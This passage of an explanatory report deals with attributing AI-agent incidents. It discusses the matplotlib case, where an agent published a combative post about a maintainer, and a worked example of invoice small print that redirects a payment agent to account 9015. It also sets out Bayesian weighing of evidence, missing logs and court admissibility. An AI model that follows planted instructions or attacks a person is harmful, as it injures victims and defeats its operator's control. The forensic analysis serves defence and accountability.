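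|---|---|---|
| Did the operator order the attack? | Session transcripts | A message from the operator before the post, or a complete record without one |
| Who made the persona combative? | File edits in the transcripts; surviving copies of SOUL.md | An edit by the agent, or a change that no session made |
| Which model wrote the post? | Session records | The model's name and any switch before the post |
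| Did an outsider suggest the attack? | Tool results and memory files | A comment or web page that proposed it |

Shambaugh had none of these files, and the operator could have edited them before releasing them. The agent's own statements could not replace the files. In one comment, it attributed its later guidance to its operator but also indicated that it had deployed itself. AI Investigations, an online collection of case files, advises treating such statements as artifacts, not testimony. In June 2026, it still listed the case as "attribution blocked".

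The missing files matter because the category of the case depends on what led to the attack. If the operator ordered it, the agent did what its user wanted and did not malfunction. If a stranger's comment gave the agent the idea, the cause was external manipulation. If the agent acted unprompted, it malfunctioned, but its instructions were so mixed that it is hard to say whether it had the information to know that its operator would object.

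*No One to Blame* (2026), which used the case to examine accountability in OpenClaw, labels conditions it could not find in public sources "not detected" instead of absent. Likewise, failing to find an order from the operator does not show that none was given.

### Agent identifiers and hosting records

Shambaugh calls for rules on identifying agents, tracing their owners and making operators liable, and for requiring platforms to enforce those rules. He had no such rules to rely on. Moltbook, a social network for agents, required only an unverified X account, and anyone could set up OpenClaw on their own machine without identifying themselves.

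An agent identifier could work like a number plate. A platform such as GitHub would give each agent account a signed credential and keep the owner's verified identity private unless someone made a serious complaint. In the matplotlib case, GitHub could then have contacted the operator on the first day and asked for the transcripts before anyone had much time to change them.

Someone who plans to do harm can avoid using an agent identifier by running the agent through an ordinary human account. To prevent that, the platform would have to tell agents from people, and might ask everyone for identification. That would hurt contributors who have good reasons to stay anonymous, and a database of their identities would attract thieves. An operator could also steal or borrow a credential. Identifiers would probably work best for careless operators, who have less reason to evade them. Even a genuine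 identifier would show only who was responsible for the agent, not whether that person ordered the attack.

Hosting firms' records would cover agents that never register anywhere. A firm that rents out servers could keep billing and connection records for a fixed period, and copy a customer's disk when it receives a valid legal request. A service that hosts open models could also record the account, the time, a hash of the weights and a hash of each request. An investigator could then check a seized transcript against the hashes without the service having to store everyone's conversations. But if the transcript is missing, the investigator can't recover the text of a request from its hash.

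Keeping such records costs money and exposes innocent customers to surveillance. Operators can also avoid being recorded by choosing a host in a country that doesn't cooperate or by running the model at home. Home computers will be able to run more capable models over time. A duty to preserve records after a complaint would be less intrusive than a duty to keep everything, but it would fail when the victim noticed the harm too late.

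Making operators liable would give identifiable ones a reason to keep good logs, but it would also give anonymous ones another reason to hide. Even when a platform can't identify an operator, it can suspend the agent's account until the operator produces the transcripts, and it can preserve the agent's posts, edits and login addresses. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the crabby-rathbun account, so that the public record of the incident would survive.

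## Weighing the evidence and stating a finding

Scott Shambaugh's 75% was a personal judgement, and nobody else can tell how much each clue contributed to it. An investigator can make such an estimate easier to check by giving every piece of evidence a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the evidence is under one cause than under another:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence | attack) / P(evidence | malfunction)

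The vertical bar means "if this was the cause". A ratio above 1 favours an attack and a ratio below 1 favours a malfunction. Evidence with a ratio of 1 is equally probable either way, so it shouldn't change anyone's mind. Bayes' rule gives the effect on the odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

### The invoice payment in numbers

The investigator can take the starting odds from the real-world incidents that Wang and colleagues studied. Of these, 10 involved an attacker and 62 did not, which gives a starting probability of 14% that an attack caused the $48,000 payment. The other figures in this calculation are invented.

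The investigator finds small print in an invoice telling the agent to pay account 9015. Suppose that such text would turn up after 60% of attacks, since some attackers would use a stolen password or another route instead. Suppose it would also turn up after 3% of malfunctions, for example because a supplier gave honest notice of a new account in small print. The ratio is 60/3, or 20:

10/62 × 20 ≈ 3.2

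Odds of 3.2 to 1 are a chance of 3.2/4.2, or 76%.

The next piece of evidence is the replay, in which the agent pays 9015 in 8 of 15 runs with the small print and in none of 15 without it. An honest notice could produce the same result, so the replay is better evidence that the text caused the payment than that a thief wrote it. Suppose that, among cases where such text is found, this result would occur in 80% of attacks and 20% of malfunctions. The likelihood ratio is then 4, which raises the odds of an attack to about 12.9 to 1, a probability of 93%.

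Now suppose the investigator finds the same e-mail on the mail server. On its own, that discovery would also have had a ratio of 20, and multiplying by 20 again would give odds of 258 to 1, or 99.6%. This is a mistake. Once the small print has turned up in the saved context window, the e-mail is almost certain to be on the mail server too, whatever the cause. The second copy helps to show that nobody forged the first, but its ratio is close to 1 and the chance stays at about 93%. The correct rule for two pieces of evidence is:

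ratio for both = ratio for the first × ratio for the second, given the first

The same mistake is easy to make with a note the agent copied from the e-mail or an AI-written summary of the transcript.

The ratios are the weakest part of the calculation, because nobody has measured how often attacks on invoice agents leave small print behind. If such text turned up after 12% of malfunctions instead of 3%, its ratio would be 5, and the chance of an attack would be 45% before the replay and 76% after it. An investigator should try several plausible values and report the range.

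Investigators of ordinary intrusions have used the same calculation to work out who is responsible. *ARCANE* (2026) describes a system that updates its estimate after each attack in a series and gives older evidence less weight.

### Why the starting odds are uncertain

A different collection of incidents would have given different starting odds. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 487 records of agent-related events disclosed since 2022. Of the records in which a generative AI agent acted and somebody suffered real harm, 44 describe attacks and 34 describe failures with no adversary.

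| Source of the starting odds | Attack to malfunction | After the small print | After the replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, real-world harm only | 10 to 62 (14%) | 76% | 93% |
| Wang and colleagues, all 199 eligible incidents | 109 to 90 (55%) | 96% | 99% |
| Kumar and colleagues, real-world harm by agents | 44 to 34 (56%) | 96% | 99% |

The 199 incidents are a poor guide to what happens to companies because 89 of them are attacks that researchers demonstrated on products. The gap between the first and third rows is harder to explain. Differences in definition probably account for part of it, since Wang and colleagues excluded incidents caused by an agent's malicious owner and put ten attack campaigns from threat reports in a separate group.

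Neither collection is a random sample. Kumar and colleagues state that their counts reflect who publishes and can't be used to estimate how often incidents occur. One independent research site supplied 75 of the 336 records in their main analysis. They searched in English, and they point out that people seldom report a safeguard that worked. They also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which is a conflict of interest. A company that pays the wrong supplier by mistake may ask for the money back and tell nobody. Unreported mistakes like this would make attacks look more common than they are.

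Choosing only similar incidents doesn't solve the problem, because it leaves too few cases to give reliable odds. Wang and colleagues found just ten incidents that involved payments or trading, and untrusted instructions were the main cause of four of them.

Some attacks are also mistaken for malfunctions. In the study by Ahad and colleagues, a log-based method attributed a failure to the model when the cause was planted documents. If an attack and a malfunction would leave the same log, that log has a ratio of 1, even if it looks like an obvious model failure. Dehghantanha and Homayoun add that an agent's natural variation between runs can give an attacker plausible deniability.

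The investigator should therefore report the likelihood ratios separately from the starting odds, so that an insurer or a court can substitute its own odds. In the invoice case, the two ratios multiply to 80. Anyone who accepts them and starts with odds of attack better than 1 to 80 should conclude that an attack is more likely than not.

### When evidence is missing

Suppose the agent's action log has no entries for the ten minutes around the payment. An intruder may have deleted them, but the gap is evidence of tampering only if the entries would normally exist. Let d be the chance that an intruder on the server would delete the entries, and g the chance that they would be missing anyway. The likelihood ratio for an intruder is:

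(d + (1 − d) × g) / g

The table uses invented figures: d is 30%, and the starting odds that an intruder was on the server are 1 to 50.

| State of the company's logging | g | Likelihood ratio | Chance of an intruder, given the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable, with rare failures | 1% | 30.7 | 38% |
| Unreliable, with frequent gaps | 25% | 1.9 | 4% |
| Switched off, or past its deletion date | 100% | 1 | 2% |

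In the last row, the missing log leaves the estimate where it started. Anyone who treats a gap as suspicious must also treat a complete log as mildly reassuring. Here an intruder would leave the log intact 70% of the time, so a complete log has a ratio of 0.7.

To know which row applies, the investigator needs to find out what the system was supposed to record. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla and colleagues, 2026) proposes that, before an agent starts work, its operator publish a signed list of what will be recorded. A court could then distinguish records that nobody arranged to keep from records that have disappeared. The design also numbers each channel's entries consecutively, so deleting entry 41 leaves a visible jump from 40 to 42, but an action that bypasses the recorder still leaves no gap.

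Similarly, if a provider withholds its logs from every customer to protect trade secrets, its refusal to hand them over is hardly evidence that it has something to hide in this case.

Investigators should state the limits of an unsuccessful search. Sardianos and colleagues would report that they found no cause within a stated search range, and would never treat that as exoneration. Kumar and colleagues follow a similar rule for safeguards, entering "unknown" when a public source doesn't mention whether a safeguard worked, as with 390 of their 487 records.

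### Likelihood and confidence

A percentage doesn't show how good the evidence behind it is. US intelligence analysts therefore separate likelihood, which is how probable a claim is, from confidence, which is how sound the basis for that judgement is. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, fixes the meaning of the words for likelihood:

| Almost no chance | Very unlikely | Unlikely | Roughly even chance | Likely | Very likely | Almost certain |
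|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | 5–20% | 20–45% | 45–55% | 55–80% | 80–95% | 95–99% |

Based on the small print alone, an attack rates as "likely" on this scale with the first set of starting odds and "almost certain" with the other two. ODNI also forbids analysts from putting a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse them.

The standards define likelihood much better than confidence. In a 2019 paper released in 2024, the US National Intelligence University (NIU) objected that the standards had never defined the confidence levels. Most agencies used "high", "moderate" and "low" but disagreed about the criteria. All gave most weight to the quality of the sources, while some also considered the number of assumptions or the potential for deception. NIU noted that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. It also argued that the two scales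 are not fully independent, since it makes no sense to call an event almost certain and then express low confidence in that judgement.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun write that AI forensics has no agreed vocabulary for uncertainty. An investigator who uses confidence levels should therefore state the criteria for each level in the report. For example, *Confidence assessment*, from the security company Sophos, defines high confidence as requiring consistent, good evidence from several sources, with few gaps and little potential for deception. For an AI incident, it would be sensible to also require at least two records that no single intruder could have changed.

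### What a written finding should contain

Gruber and Hilgert describe attribution as interpretation because it only reasons about evidence that investigators have already found. A report should keep the recovered facts separate from the interpretation so that a reader can accept the facts while rejecting the interpretation. The separation also has practical uses, because the kind of attribution someone needs depends on the decision they face, as Lin (2016) argues in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*. The invoice company, for example, can block small print without knowing who wrote it. Lin adds that naming the party ultimately responsible also raises legal and political questions.

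The report should begin with the access the investigator had. At the invoice company, that was the logs, the settings and the retrieval store, but not the model's weights. It can then make four separate claims:

| Claim | Finding | Confidence and reason | Alternative not excluded | What would change the finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | The agent almost certainly requested the payment | High: the transcript, bank record and network log match | An intruder on the agent's server forged the request | Signs of an intruder on that server |
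| By what route | Small print in an invoice very likely redirected the payment | Moderate: the replay supports this, but with only 15 runs of each version | An old supplier record contributed | Payments to 9015 in further runs without the small print |
| Why | Someone likely planted the text to steal the money | Low: this depends on estimated ratios and the supplier's word | The supplier gave honest notice of a new account | Bank records showing that the supplier owns 9015 |
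| By whom | Undetermined | None given: the investigator has no login records for the supplier's mailbox | A thief, the supplier or one of its employees | Those login records, or the identity of the account's owner |

The third finding is only "likely", although the main calculation gave 93%, because the more cautious ratio of 5 gave 76%.

Confidence can vary from claim to claim within a report on a tampered model. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's case of the financial agent, the firm's final report combines its own evidence with the provider's and grades each claim by the level of access that supports it. If a provider refuses to share evidence, Dehghantanha and Homayoun want the report to record that gap.

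### What a court would ask

A court must decide whether evidence is admissible before it decides what the evidence proves. In an ordinary US civil case, the claimant has to show that their account is more likely true than not. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which courts generally don't express as a percentage. An intelligence analyst can report a roughly even chance, but a court has to decide the case, so if the evidence is evenly balanced, the party with the burden of proof loses.

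On paper, a 76% chance of an attack would be enough for a civil claim. But the figure would come from an expert, and Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party calling the expert to show that the testimony:

- will help the judge or jury;
- rests on sufficient facts or data;
- comes from reliable principles and methods;
- applies those methods reliably to the case.

The ratio of 20 would probably fail the second test, because no data support it. The replay would do better, since another expert could repeat it and calculate how often chance alone would produce such a result. Sardianos and colleagues note that a method's error rate is one of the factors in *Daubert*, the leading US decision on expert evidence. In the EU, admissibility depends mostly on national law.

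Ordinary logs come under a different rule, Rule 901(b)(9), which lets a party authenticate a record by showing that the system that made it produces accurate results. *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses an official memo from October 2025 that criticised the rule's wording for confusing authenticity with reliability. The memo also warned that repealing the rule could make it harder to authenticate simple machine records.

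The law is least settled for the output of an AI system, such as an AI analyst's summary of a thousand transcripts. Rule 702 applies if a testifying expert relies on the summary, but doesn't clearly apply if the witness merely ran the program. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts the federal rules, has proposed a Rule 707 to close this gap by applying the same four tests. It worries that errors inside the program may be hard to detect and that nobody can cross-examine an AI process. After public comment, the committee revised the draft so that a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system produced reliable evidence, and would have to notify the other side.

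The rule is not in force, and the committee did not recommend adopting it. According to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the committee above it sent the draft back for further study in June 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away. More recently, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Ontario is moving faster. Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026) reported that the province was drafting civil rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes, with the text due in November.

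For now, an investigator who expects a dispute in a US court should have an expert ready to explain any AI tool used in the inquiry, and should keep the original records so that the other side can check the tool's output.

### When the cause is undetermined or mixed

Sometimes reasonable assumptions lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the invoice company has the bank's record of the payment but its own logs have expired. An order under the agent's login is about as probable after an attack as after a malfunction, so the chance of an attack stays at its starting value, which reasonable assumptions put anywhere from 14% to 56%. The right finding is "undetermined", with a list of the records that would have settled the question. Writing "no evidence of an attack" would be accurate, but many readers would take it to mean there was no attack.

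An attack and a flaw can also both contribute to a loss, but the calculation above leaves this case out because it treats attack and malfunction as the only two possibilities. Suppose the company's software should have blocked any payment to an account missing from the payee list, but a faulty update had disabled that check. The investigator replays the incident four ways, with and without the small print and with the check on or off. If money reaches 9015 only when the small print is present and the check is off, removing the small print or restoring the check would have prevented the loss. The cause is still external manipulation, because outside text changed what the agent did. The finding should also include the broken check as a contributing flaw, since an insurer may need to know about both.

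With several agents, removing one suspect at a time can give the wrong answer. Sardianos and colleagues propose a measure for this:

ρ = (v(all) − sum of v(each)) / v(all)

Here v(all) is how much the chance of harm falls when the investigator removes all the agents from the replay, and v(each) is how much it falls when only one is removed. If one agent has to approve the payment and another has to send it, removing either prevents the harm, and ρ is (1 − 2)/1, or −1. If two agents read the same invoice and each would pay it whenever the other didn't, removing only one changes nothing, and ρ is 1. An attacker could deliberately spread a fraud over interchangeable agents in this way, so that an investigator who tests them one at a time clears them all.
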